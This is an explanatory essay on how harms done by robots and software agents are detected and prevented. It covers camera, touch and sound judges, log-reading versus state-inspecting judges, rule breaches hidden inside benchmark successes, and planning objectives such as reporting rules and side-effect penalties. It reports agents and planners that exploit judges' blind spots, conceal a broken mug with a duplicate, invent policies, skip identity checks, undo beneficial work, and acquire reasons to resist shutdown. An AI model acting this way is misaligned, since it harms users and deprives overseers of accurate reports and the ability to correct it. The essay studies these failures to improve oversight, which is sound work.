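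The researchers then reviewed 100 attempts by hand and gave each failure a main cause. SOLE-R1 most often failed by missing a contact or a change of state, which caused 34% of its failures, compared with 14% to 19% for GPT-5 and two Gemini models. These percentages are shares of each model's own failures, so they don't show that SOLE-R1 missed more events than the others. The other models most often failed by seeing successes that hadn't happened, which caused 35% to 42% of their failures and 9% of SOLE-R1's.

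Schroeder and colleagues give several reasons for the missed events. A latch may release or a button may click between two of the moments the model examines in the video. The gripper may block the wrist camera's view, or the change may affect very few pixels.

If an event is visible for d seconds and the judge receives one frame every T seconds, the chance that a frame shows it is d/T, up to a maximum of 1. At one frame per second, a spill that stays visible for 20 seconds is certain to appear, but a knock that lasts a tenth of a second has a 10% chance. Even if a frame does show the knock, it may only show a mug touching a shelf, which would look the same if the mug had been placed gently.

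These judges supplied rewards for training, so robots could learn to exploit what the judges miss, as happened with the cabinet drawers in CRITICHACK. A judge that isn't used in training avoids that problem, but it can still miss the knock.

### Touch, force and sound

Other sensors can pick up contact that a camera misses. *CoTacWAM* (2026) reports how accurately a robot could detect contact and classify its strength using different inputs:

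| Input | Contact detected correctly | Strength classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Touch pads on both sides of the gripper | 99.9% | 93.3% |
| Left pad only | 95.6% | 84.0% |
| Right pad only | 87.7% | 85.0% |
| Wrist input only | 92.2% | 79.0% |

The strength of a contact can separate a bump from a gentle touch, but a strong force doesn't prove that something went wrong. In *CoTacWAM*, a plug that slides correctly into its socket can meet as much resistance as one that hits the panel beside it. The robot therefore runs a small network over the recent history of forces and movements, and confirms a failure only if the network's score stays high for some time. This prevents false alarms from brief peaks in force, but the knock that cracks a mug is also a brief peak. A log meant for finding damage would have to keep those peaks even if most of them are harmless.

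*Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) found that touch sensors could replace the close-up view from a wrist camera. On three tasks that depended on contact, robots with touch sensors and no wrist camera succeeded more often than robots with a wrist camera and no touch sensors, and the difference was statistically significant on two of them. The experiments used one type of robot and one type of sensor.

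Microphones are cheaper and can pick up sound from parts of the scene that the gripper isn't touching. *MicCheck* (2025) attached an ordinary clip-on microphone to a robot, and a classifier could tell ten materials apart by sound with 92.9% accuracy. Adding sound to vision also raised the success rate from 40% to 80% in a task that involved pouring bottle caps. In *Audio-Visual Contact Classification for Tree Structures in Agriculture* (2025), sound was better for detecting that a robot had touched something, and vision was better for working out what it had touched. In run C, a microphone might pick up the crack, and the video could show which object the robot was holding at the time.

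None of these experiments involved damage, so they measure how well robots detect contact rather than harm. The pads also detect only what reaches the gripper, so they may register nothing if the robot's elbow knocks over a vase.

### The same harms, seen by two judges

To compare recordings with inspections fairly, researchers need both for the same runs, and both are much easier to get with software. A computer can log every command an agent gives, and a judge can examine the files afterward without disturbing them.

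*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compares three judges built on the same language model. The run judge read the task, the agent's actions and its final message. The state judge saw none of these but had read-only tools for examining the agent's environment. It first listed the harms that might have occurred, then looked for evidence of each. The combined judge had both the run judge's material and the state judge's tools. All three received the same general definition of harm.

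The episodes came from three existing sets of tests. In one, agents worked with the files on a computer, and the harms included copying private data to an unauthorized place. In another, they used a web browser, and the harms included altering saved passwords and payment cards. The third, OS-Harm, covers general computer use. The run judge and the state judge both gave a verdict on 127 episodes in which real harm had occurred:

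| Episodes | Caught by both | State judge only | Run judge only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer files | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Web browser | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| OS-Harm | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| All | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 |

The run judge caught 60% of the harms, the state judge caught 78%, and at least one of the two caught 86%.

The state judge's lead depends on which harms the tests include. In the file and browser tests, an independent check of the computer had to confirm each harm, so the tests excluded harms that left no trace on it. Setia and colleagues acknowledge that such tests understate the value of the log. On OS-Harm, where people had labeled the episodes by reading the logs, the run judge did slightly better than the state judge.

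The OS-Harm figures also don't quite compare reading a log with inspecting a system. No live computer was left to examine, so the state judge worked from the original files and recordings of the screen at each step, which is more like watching a video of the run. In the file and browser tests, where the state judge inspected the actual system, it alone caught 27 of 66 harms and the run judge alone caught 2. One of those 2 is doubtful, because the system may have contained the harmful change before the agent started.

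Eight of the ten harms that only the run judge caught came from OS-Harm. In these eight, the agent obeyed a harmful instruction but left the computer unchanged. They are the closest match to erased harm, but the harm lay in what the agent agreed to do, not in a mess it made and then removed, as the robot did in run B.

### The decoy card and the deleted file

In one browser episode, which resembles run D, the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a decoy. This looked like an ordinary edit in the log, and the run judge reported no harm. The test's own automatic check missed it too. The state judge caught it by looking at what the browser now contained. It also caught a substitution in the file tests that the run judge missed.

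Two cases are too few to show that inspection is generally better at finding substitutions. They were also easier than run D, since a decoy card has different details from the real one. If the agent had deleted the card and entered the same details again, the user would have lost nothing, because a saved card is only information, unlike the grandmother's mug.

In another episode, the agent deleted a file. The state judge found no file but couldn't tell whether there had ever been one. An inventory from before the run would have shown that there had. The log contained the command that deleted the file, but the run judge didn't report a harm. Only the combined judge, which could connect the command with the missing file, judged the episode correctly.

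A third miss happened because the state judge checked too early. An agent had set up a program to record what the user typed, but the program had no effect until after the check.

The tests' own checks did far worse than either judge on the file episodes, catching 8 of 44 harms. Each check was written for one expected route, so a check that looks for a stolen file in one folder misses it if the agent saves it in another. Setia and colleagues deliberately varied the routes to expose this weakness, so the figure doesn't indicate how such checks would perform in ordinary use. A broad comparison of the system before and after the run could have caught many of these changes, as long as it covered the places where they occurred.

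### False alarms

OS-Harm also included 86 harmless episodes on which both judges gave a verdict. The run judge wrongly reported harm in 6 of them and the state judge in 14. At least one judge did so in 15 (17%). In the browser tests, neither judge raised a false alarm, but the state judge declined to give a verdict on 26 of 75 episodes, all of them harmless.

A false alarm rate of 17% would be a problem if harm were rare. Suppose that one run in 100 does harm and the two judges perform as they did on OS-Harm, where together they caught 77% of the harms. In 10,000 runs, they would catch 77 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 1,700 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 23 would be genuine.

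Setia and colleagues think much of this comes from how they set up the state judge, and would improve if the judge had to cite specific evidence for each accusation. They also suggest investigating episodes where the two judges disagree. On OS-Harm, the judges agreed on 123 of 147 episodes, and 15% of those shared verdicts were wrong. A person would have to examine the other 24. Skipping that review and counting an episode as harmful if either judge flagged it would have given the wrong verdict on 20% of all episodes.

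### Why one judge with both sources did no better

The combined judge, which sees all the evidence, caught 102 of the 127 harms across the three sets of tests. That was slightly more than the state judge's 99 but fewer than the 109 that at least one of the separate judges caught. The combined judge also raised about as many false alarms as the state judge.

The combined judge had the same tools as the state judge but used them less. On OS-Harm, it looked up evidence an average of 7.4 times per episode, compared with 18.5 for the state judge. Once it had an account of what happened, it tended to stop investigating. In one browser episode, the state judge found a harm involving a payment card, but the combined judge read the log and reported no harm.

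The difference in effort is far too large to be chance, but the difference in harms caught is less certain because it is only 7 out of 127 and each judge examined each episode only once. A combined judge that had to finish its inspection before opening the log might do better. Keeping the judges separate costs about 1.7 times as much per episode as using the combined judge.

Parts of the log may also be misleading because the agent or the person instructing it wrote them. In one experiment, Setia and colleagues changed only the wording of the task, keeping the harmful command and its result the same. The run judge caught 4 of 6 harms when the task asked the agent to confirm that it had followed instructions, but 1 of 6 when the task also stated that everything was fully authorized. The state judge caught all 6 both times. With so few trials, the drop could be chance, but the run judge's explanations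 also suggest that the wording matters. In 27 of its 31 misses on the file and browser tests, it described the action as authorized, routine, requested or otherwise acceptable.

A robot's written summary of its work has the same weakness. Video from a fixed camera outside the robot's control is more trustworthy, although a reassuring instruction that comes with it may still mislead the judge.

### Successes that broke the rules

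Other studies start from successful runs and count how many broke procedure. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) used τ-bench, where agents handle customer requests for an airline and a shop. The benchmark mainly checks whether the company's database ends up correct. A GPT-5 judge then read the full conversations and checked whether the agents had followed company policy, reported information accurately, done what they said they had done, and heeded the customer's wishes and questions.

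Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs contained at least one breach, depending on the model and the type of business. When only runs without a breach counted as successes, GPT-5's success rate in the shop fell from 79% to 58%, and Mistral Large 3's success rate with the airline fell from 40% to 9%. The ranking of models also changed. In the shop, Mistral Large 3 succeeded more often than Kimi K2 Thinking overall (68% versus 61%) but less often without a breach (16% versus 27%).

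Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed 94% to 95% of the flags, depending on the model. This is good evidence that most of the flagged breaches were real, but it doesn't show how many breaches the judge missed.

Many of the breaches were things the agents said, such as an invented policy or a wrong price. These accounted for about 35% of GPT-5's breaches in the airline cases and 65% of Kimi K2 Thinking's. A customer who believes a false policy may make a bad decision weeks later, and that harm is hidden because the database remains correct.

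*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) reports a still higher rate. Its tool, AgentPex, extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks the agent's conversations against them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned a perfect score in 58 conversations from a later version of τ-bench, but it broke at least one rule in 48 of them.

That 83% is a poor measure of harm, because many of the breaches were trivial. In 449 of the 723 breaches across all of Claude's conversations, including the failures, the agent wrote to the customer and used a software tool in the same message. The instructions prohibited this, but it usually didn't affect the outcome. In one conversation, AgentPex also flagged the agent for remarking that a customer's itinerary now made more sense.

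Other breaches were more serious. Sharma and colleagues found 30 cases in which Claude changed something without checking afterward that the change had worked. In 7 cases, OpenAI's o4-mini changed a customer's account without first verifying the customer's identity. If the person was the real customer, the database still ended up correct, and the objection, as with the running fan, is to the risk.

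### From office software to kitchens

The software experiments support the general point that a log and an inspection miss different harms, since a log may omit an action's effects and an inspection may omit its history. The same is true in a kitchen, but the proportions from the experiments probably don't apply there because both kinds of evidence are different.

The run judge might do worse in a kitchen than on a software task, unless the camera shows a consequence that a list of commands would leave out. A software log can list every command exactly, and a judge can search it in seconds, but a kitchen camera records only what is in front of it, and somebody has to work out from the pixels that the robot dropped a mug.

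A kitchen is also harder to inspect. The state judge could open any file without altering it, but inspecting a kitchen means opening cartons, moving furniture and picking things up. Some tests also do damage, since the surest way to find out how much weight a cracked shelf can bear is to load it until it breaks. A complete inventory beforehand takes a computer moments but could take a person all day.

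In one respect, damage is easier to detect in a kitchen than on a computer. A deleted file can leave no trace, whereas a broken mug leaves pieces, and a robot that throws them away may still miss a splinter under the table.

Some harms have no real counterpart in these tests. For example, a file system has no record of a cat being frightened, and a camera might show the cat running from the room without showing why.

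## Making the path part of the objective

Recordings and inspections reveal harm after the robot has done it. To prevent harm, the planner has to account for it while comparing plans. It could compare the scene with more pictures along the way, penalize harmful steps, apply rules to the whole run, or penalize side effects in general.

### More pictures along the way

The smallest change is to keep comparing pictures but to do it more often. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), the planner produces its own intermediate goals. It first uses a world model that predicts in long strides to find a rough route to the goal image. The first predicted embedding on that route, z̃₁, becomes a subgoal. The planner then uses a second world model, which predicts in short steps, to find the actions a that minimize

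‖ z̃₁ − F(a; z₁) ‖

where z₁ is the embedding of the current image, F(a; z₁) is the last embedding predicted for those actions, and ‖ ‖ adds up absolute differences. After each step the robot takes a new image and plans again at both levels.

With a single goal image, a real robot arm picked up and placed a cup in 70% of trials and a box in 60%. V-JEPA 2-AC planned directly toward the same images and never succeeded. In PILOT, Liu and colleagues instead used a video generator to draw six subgoal images from a written instruction. The robot succeeded in 68.8% of trials on the four tasks that planning toward the final image had never solved.

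Subgoals help because reaching for an object often makes the scene look less like the goal for a while. The researchers added them to make robots succeed, not to prevent damage, and each comparison still covers only one moment. If the robot spills coffee and wipes it up between two comparisons, it gets no penalty for the spill.

A longer-lasting spill might be penalized, depending on how the subgoals are generated. PILOT generates all its images at the start, so they would presumably show a clean table, and coffee still on the table at the next subgoal would worsen the match. The hierarchical planner predicts new subgoals from the current scene at every step. After a spill, an accurate prediction of the next few seconds includes the coffee, so the spill hardly affects the match.

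Adding more images does little to prevent the problems in the other runs. The crack in run C never faces the camera, and the chip in run E is just as small in each added image. Fixed subgoals could slightly discourage the substitution in run D, because an arm reaching into a cupboard doesn't match a picture of an arm carrying a mug from the table. But once the gripper holds the duplicate, the scene matches that picture as well as it would with the original.

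### Charging for harmful steps

A path cost adds up charges for what happens at each step. If p is the charge for one step and λ is its weight, the planner minimizes

J = c(ẑ_T, g) + λ · Σₜ p(ẑₜ, aₜ)

where ẑₜ is the predicted embedding at step t, aₜ is the action, and T is the last step. The charge could be for contact, for force above some limit, or for the predicted probability of a spill. Wiping up the coffee later doesn't remove the earlier charges from the sum.

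An objective that scores the path has to penalize harm specifically. *Traj-LeWM* (2026) scores the whole predicted path as well as its end, but it does so to find plans that reach the goal more reliably, and it has no separate penalty for damage.

A designer can set a limit on the total penalty instead of giving it a weight. *Constrained cross-entropy*, which *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) builds on, keeps only candidate plans whose total predicted penalty is below the limit and looks for the best among them. The designer then doesn't have to decide how much spilled coffee to accept for a slightly better final image. But the standard version treats the predicted penalties as exact, so a plan that exceeds the limit can pass because of a prediction error.

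Deng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Triggered Search*, added a similar check to an existing goal-image planner without retraining its world model. They trained a small network, R, to estimate risk from the model's predictions, using labels from the simulator that marked safety violations. A plan passes if

maxⱼ R(ẑⱼ, aⱼ) ≤ τ

where j runs over blocks of five actions and τ is a threshold. If the original plan passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the planner searches for the most similar plan that passes.

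In one test, a simulated two-joint arm had to reach a target without crossing forbidden zones. With the original planner, the arm reached the target in 81.5% of runs but did so without a violation in only 8.5%. Searching harder for plans that ended near the goal barely changed this. With the risk check, the arm reached the target in 79.7% of runs and did so without a violation in 50.2%. Judged only by the arm's final position, the planner would have seemed slightly worse with the check. Violations still occurred in 37.8% of runs with the check.

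A robot that chooses the safe plan most similar to its original plan can freeze. If the original plan moves into an obstacle at speed v and the safe alternative slides sideways at speed w, the usual squared distance between them is v² + w². This is smallest when w = 0, so the robot stops. Deng and colleagues added a penalty for changing speed, (w − v)². The total is then smallest at w = v/2, so the robot keeps moving around the obstacle.

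Forbidden zones are easier to define than spills. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, trained a classifier ℓ on images labeled safe or unsafe, with negative scores meaning unsafe. They then computed a value for each embedding z:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

where z′ is the predicted embedding after action a. V is the worst safety score that the robot will encounter if it does its best from now on. It can turn negative before anything has visibly gone wrong, for example when the robot has pulled up an open bag of candy so fast that some will spill whatever it does next. A safety controller takes over before the robot reaches that point. It reduced failures by 63.6% compared with the ordinary controller alone.

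All these methods penalize only what the model predicts. Nakamura and colleagues say that their assurance holds only in the robot's "representation of the world". If the world model no longer represents the vase behind the box, pushing the box brings no penalty. Gaps in the training recordings have a similar effect. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives an example in which the recordings never show the robot entering a dangerous area, so the world model has not learned to predict that failure.

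A path cost can still account for damage that the camera can't see by penalizing what causes it. If the world model predicts force, a penalty for hitting the shelf too hard applies to runs C and E, however small the chip and whichever way the crack faces. The penalty won't apply to a gentle knock that still cracks thin porcelain.

### After the mug has broken

A path cost discourages breaking the mug but not hiding the damage. Suppose a breakage costs 1. At the start, a careful plan costs 0 and a plan to break and replace the mug costs 1, so the planner chooses the careful one. But if the mug breaks by accident, none of the remaining plans includes another breakage, so the breakage cost doesn't affect the choice between them. In the earlier example with ten mismatched patches, calling for help still costs 0.078 and shelving a duplicate still costs 0, so the planner shelves the duplicate.

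Carrying the earlier penalty forward adds 1 to every remaining plan's total, which doesn't change their ranking. The objective has to score a concealed breakage worse than a reported one.

### Rules for the whole run

Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about the order of events. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, including G ("at every step"), F ("now or at some later step") and U ("until"). With ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", a designer can write:

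- **G ¬spilled.** There is never coffee on the table.
- **¬placed U clean.** The apple doesn't go on the plate until the plate is clean. Strictly, this also requires the plate to become clean at some point.
- **G (broken → F reported).** If a mug breaks, the robot tells the owner before the run ends.

Rewarding the robot for calling for help could give it a reason to break mugs. The reporting rule avoids this problem because a careful run satisfies it without any report, so the robot gains nothing by breaking a mug. Run D violates the rule unless the robot tells the owner.

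In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) test household agents against rules of this kind. They check whether a language model can translate safety rules from English into logic, whether its plans obey the rules, and whether its actions obey them in a simulator. For the last check, they run each task five times and merge the runs into a tree. A "never" rule must hold on every branch. This can expose violations, but it doesn't guarantee that runs outside the sample would obey the rule.

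Their updated results include these three models:

| Model | Rules translated correctly | Plans that work and are safe | Runs that reach the goal | Runs that reach it safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 86.9% | 67.8% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 87.7% | 60.2% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5% | 88.8% | 54.7% | 15.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the nine models at translating rules and at planning, yet it finished safely in only 15% of runs. Evidently, a model can state a rule and still fail to follow it. But the plans and runs used different simulators, so the drop from one to the other is not due to execution alone.

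*SENTINEL* is mainly a test, but it can help prevent harm if the agent gets the results in time to change its plan. Zhan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 rule-based feedback showing its exact violations and let it revise its work up to three times. Its safety rate rose by 10.8%, compared with 5.2% when the feedback came from a language model acting as a judge. That judge missed or misidentified the danger in nearly 83% of unsafe runs. In one task, a metal spoon was already in the microwave, and the agent removed it before heating the food when given the rule-based feedback but never removed it when given the judge's.

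The simulator gave the checker a label for whether there was metal in the microwave. A real kitchen has no such labels, so a camera, another sensor or a person has to detect that a mug has broken before the reporting rule can apply.

### A small memory

A reward machine turns rules like these into rewards for training or planning. As *Reward Machines* (2020) describes it, it is a finite-state machine, which means that it has a fixed set of memory states and moves between them when certain events occur. If u is the current memory state and L is the set of labels that are true at this step, then

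u′ = δᵤ(u, L), and the reward is δᵣ(u, u′)

Each reward depends on both the memory and the scene. For the robot that borrows one of two mugs, one memory state per mug is enough.

A machine for breakages needs a little more. Using the values from the earlier example with the owner who sees only a tidy shelf, the designer could set these rewards:

| Memory state when the run ends | Reward |
|---|---|
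| Nothing has broken | 10 |
| A mug has broken and the owner doesn't know | −10 |
| A mug has broken and the robot has told the owner | −2 |

A careful run earns the most reward, and reporting an accident earns more than hiding it. Putting a duplicate on the shelf doesn't return the machine to its first state.

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective and proves that reward machines and temporal logic can each express tasks that the other can't. A single temporal logic formula is either true or false for a run, so "never break a mug" is false whether the agent breaks one mug or ten, whereas a reward machine can penalize each breakage.

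Mistaken labels are a serious problem for a machine that never clears a recorded breakage. If software wrongly reports a breakage in a hypothetical 1% of images and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report in 300 images is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Nearly every run of that length in which nothing broke would then end in the wrong memory state.

*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping a probability for each memory state. A vision-language model labels the images, and the system updates the probabilities using the model's known error rates. Suppose the model detects 90% of breakages and wrongly reports one in 1% of images of an intact mug, and the mug has a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking between one image and the next. One report of a breakage then raises its probability to about 8%, and a second in a row raises it to about 89%, provided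 that the broken mug stays in view. The method also uses physical constraints. If a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, a mistaken "drawer open" label can't complete the task while the drawer is locked.

These updates don't fully solve the problem. A shadow that looks like a crack can cause the same false report in every image, and a robot that quickly bins the pieces leaves few images for the model to label. Parac and colleagues also estimate the error rates from runs with correct labels, which somebody has to provide.

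### Penalties for lost options

Path costs and rules require somebody to name the harm in advance. Side-effect penalties are an attempt to avoid this. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, charge an agent for making states of the world unreachable:

d(s; b) = (1/N) · Σₓ max( R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

Here s is the current state and b is a baseline, such as the state the room would be in if the robot had done nothing. The sum runs over all N possible states x. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the robot can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. The agent's reward falls by β·d, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

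The worked example has two vases, each either intact or broken, which makes four states. When both are intact, the agent can reach all four. Once vase 1 is broken, it can reach only the current state and the one with both vases broken, so the penalty is 2/4 = 1/2. If the agent breaks vase 2 as well, only one state is left and the penalty rises to 3/4. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent can still restore the baseline, reaches its maximum after the first breakage, so it gives the agent no reason to spare the second vase.

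Krakovna and colleagues also compare the state in which only vase 1 is broken with a baseline in which only vase 2 is broken. Each has one broken vase, but the penalty is 1/4 because the state records which vase is broken.

### When a duplicate replaces the original

That detail decides how the penalty treats run D. Suppose the grandmother's mug is on the shelf and an identical one is in the cupboard. The robot breaks the grandmother's mug and puts the other in its place. The penalty then depends on how the designer describes the state:

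| What the state records | Reachable before | Reachable after | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a blue mug is on the shelf | 2 of 2 states | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| How many blue mugs are intact | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1/3 |
| Which blue mugs are intact | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 |

If the state records only what is on the shelf, the robot gets no penalty for substituting a mug. Counting the mugs lets the objective penalize the loss of one, but the robot can cancel the penalty by ordering another. Recording which mugs are intact makes the penalty permanent, however many replacements the robot buys.

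Even this doesn't distinguish the grandmother's mug from the spare, since breaking either one carries a penalty of 1/2. The owner would have to give extra weight to states in which the grandmother's mug is intact. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning such weights from human feedback.

The same problem arises in versions meant for larger environments. Comparing every pair of states is feasible only in tiny simulated worlds, so the 2018 paper also defines a version that gives credit for reaching a state similar to the original one. The credit is e^(−δ), where δ is the distance between the two states. If δ came from image embeddings, a perfect duplicate would have δ = 0 and earn the full credit of e⁰ = 1, the same as the original.

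Relative reachability also does little to penalize erased harm. In run B, the robot can wipe up the spill, so no state becomes unreachable and the simplest version applies no penalty. A version that gives less credit for states that take longer to reach applies a small penalty until the table is clean. Relative reachability does penalize using the last paper towels if the state includes them and the robot can't buy more. It doesn't penalize frightening the cat unless the state records the fright.

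### Undoing that helps and undoing that hurts

A side-effect penalty can give an agent a reason to undo its own work, a behavior researchers call offsetting. In one of the 2018 experiments, a vase is about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, some versions of the penalty treat the intact vase as a side effect. With those penalties, the agent takes the vase off the belt, collects the reward, and then puts the vase back to break.

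The stepwise baseline prevents this by comparing the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only that action. The agent therefore receives one penalty for each effect and no reward for undoing it.

But some undoing is useful. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise penalty includes the expected breakage as soon as the robot opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce it, so the penalty gives the robot no reason to close the door.

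The robot shouldn't undo saving the vase on the belt, because that was the purpose of the task. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop, so the robot should close it afterwards. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo either action, while the do-nothing baseline allows the robot to undo both. For this reason, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, called offsetting "still an unsolved problem".

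The 2020 paper had suggested letting the agent undo any effect but rewarding every state in which the task is complete, so that putting the vase back on the belt would lose reward. Lindner and colleagues objected that some tasks have no distinct finished state, and that a large enough reward could lead the agent to ignore harm done after completion. An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing also has a reason to resist being switched off. Lindner and colleagues instead proposed using a causal graph, so that the agent would leave the consequences of the goal alone but could undo its other effects. They left open how to do this for tasks without a goal state.

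A goal image already protects some results in the way the 2020 paper suggested, because putting the mug back on the table spoils the match. But run D remains a problem even with the causal proposal, because the breakage isn't a consequence of having the mug on the shelf, so the robot is allowed to undo it. If the state can't distinguish the duplicate from the original, a replacement counts as undoing the damage, and a penalty that lasts until the damage is undone would encourage the swap.

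Later work has given these penalties a firmer basis. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) treats them as a sensible policy for an agent that will learn its true objective only later and should stay able to pursue many plausible ones until then. For example, a robot should be careful with an old mug because it may learn only afterward that the mug belonged to somebody's grandmother. Research appears to have made less progress on the offsetting problem. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, under which the shopping robot had no reason to close the door.

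Scaling up is also difficult. Krakovna and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate their 2020 penalty. In a simple grid world, the approximation reduced broken vases from 1 per episode to 0.12. The exact calculation ran out of memory in a larger puzzle, which still has far fewer possible states than a kitchen, but the approximation reduced side effects there from 3 to about 1.

### What each remedy catches

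The table assumes that each remedy works as intended and gives the main condition for catching each harm.

| Harm | More goal images | Path cost | Temporal rules or reward machine | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: the spill | If it lasts until a comparison | If the model predicts it | If a sensor or person detects it | Little or nothing |
| B: the last paper towels | No | If the model tracks supplies | If a rule covers supplies | If the state includes them and the robot can't restock |
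| C: the hidden crack | No | If the model predicts the knock | If a sensor detects the knock | If the state records the crack |
| D: breaking the mug | If the damage shows at a comparison | If the model predicts it | If a sensor or person detects it | If the state records which mugs are intact |
| D: hiding the breakage | No | No | Yes, with a reporting rule and a detected breakage | No |
| E: the small chip | Barely | If the model predicts the knock | If a sensor detects the knock | If the state records the chip |

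### The cost of saying what matters

A goal image is attractive mainly because nobody has to list what matters, and these remedies seem to give up that advantage. The risk check needs labeled violations, temporal rules need named events, and relative reachability needs a state description that includes the right things. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) uses two benchmark tasks. Touching a vase is allowed in one and a violation in the other, and a planner can't tell which rule applies by looking at the vase.

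General penalties don't remove the need for such decisions either. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The controller may choose a process that makes a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen.

The objection is right that a picture alone can't supply this information, but supplying it takes less work than the objection suggests, because many rules apply to almost every household task. Somebody can write "don't hit things hard" and "report breakages" once and use them with thousands of goal images. Leaving out such rules is also a choice about what matters, since a goal image alone gives no weight to anything outside the picture.

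Some items on the list can be pictures. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user supply an image of something that must not happen, and a safety filter steers the robot away from predicted states that resemble it. This would work for a puddle of coffee on the table, but not for a crack on the far side of a mug or a swap between identical mugs, because a picture can't show either one.

Language models could draft more of the rules, but they would leave gaps. GPT-4o named only about half of the hazards in IS-Bench, and GPT-5.5 mistranslated more than a quarter of the rules in *SENTINEL*.

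No general list can show which of the owner's mugs is irreplaceable. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high side-effect penalty should also be a reason to ask a person. A robot about to carry an old mug past a hard shelf edge could then ask whether the mug is special, and the owner wouldn't have to catalog the whole cupboard in advance. The robot has to ask before it picks up the mug, and it will ask only if its world model predicts that the mug might break.
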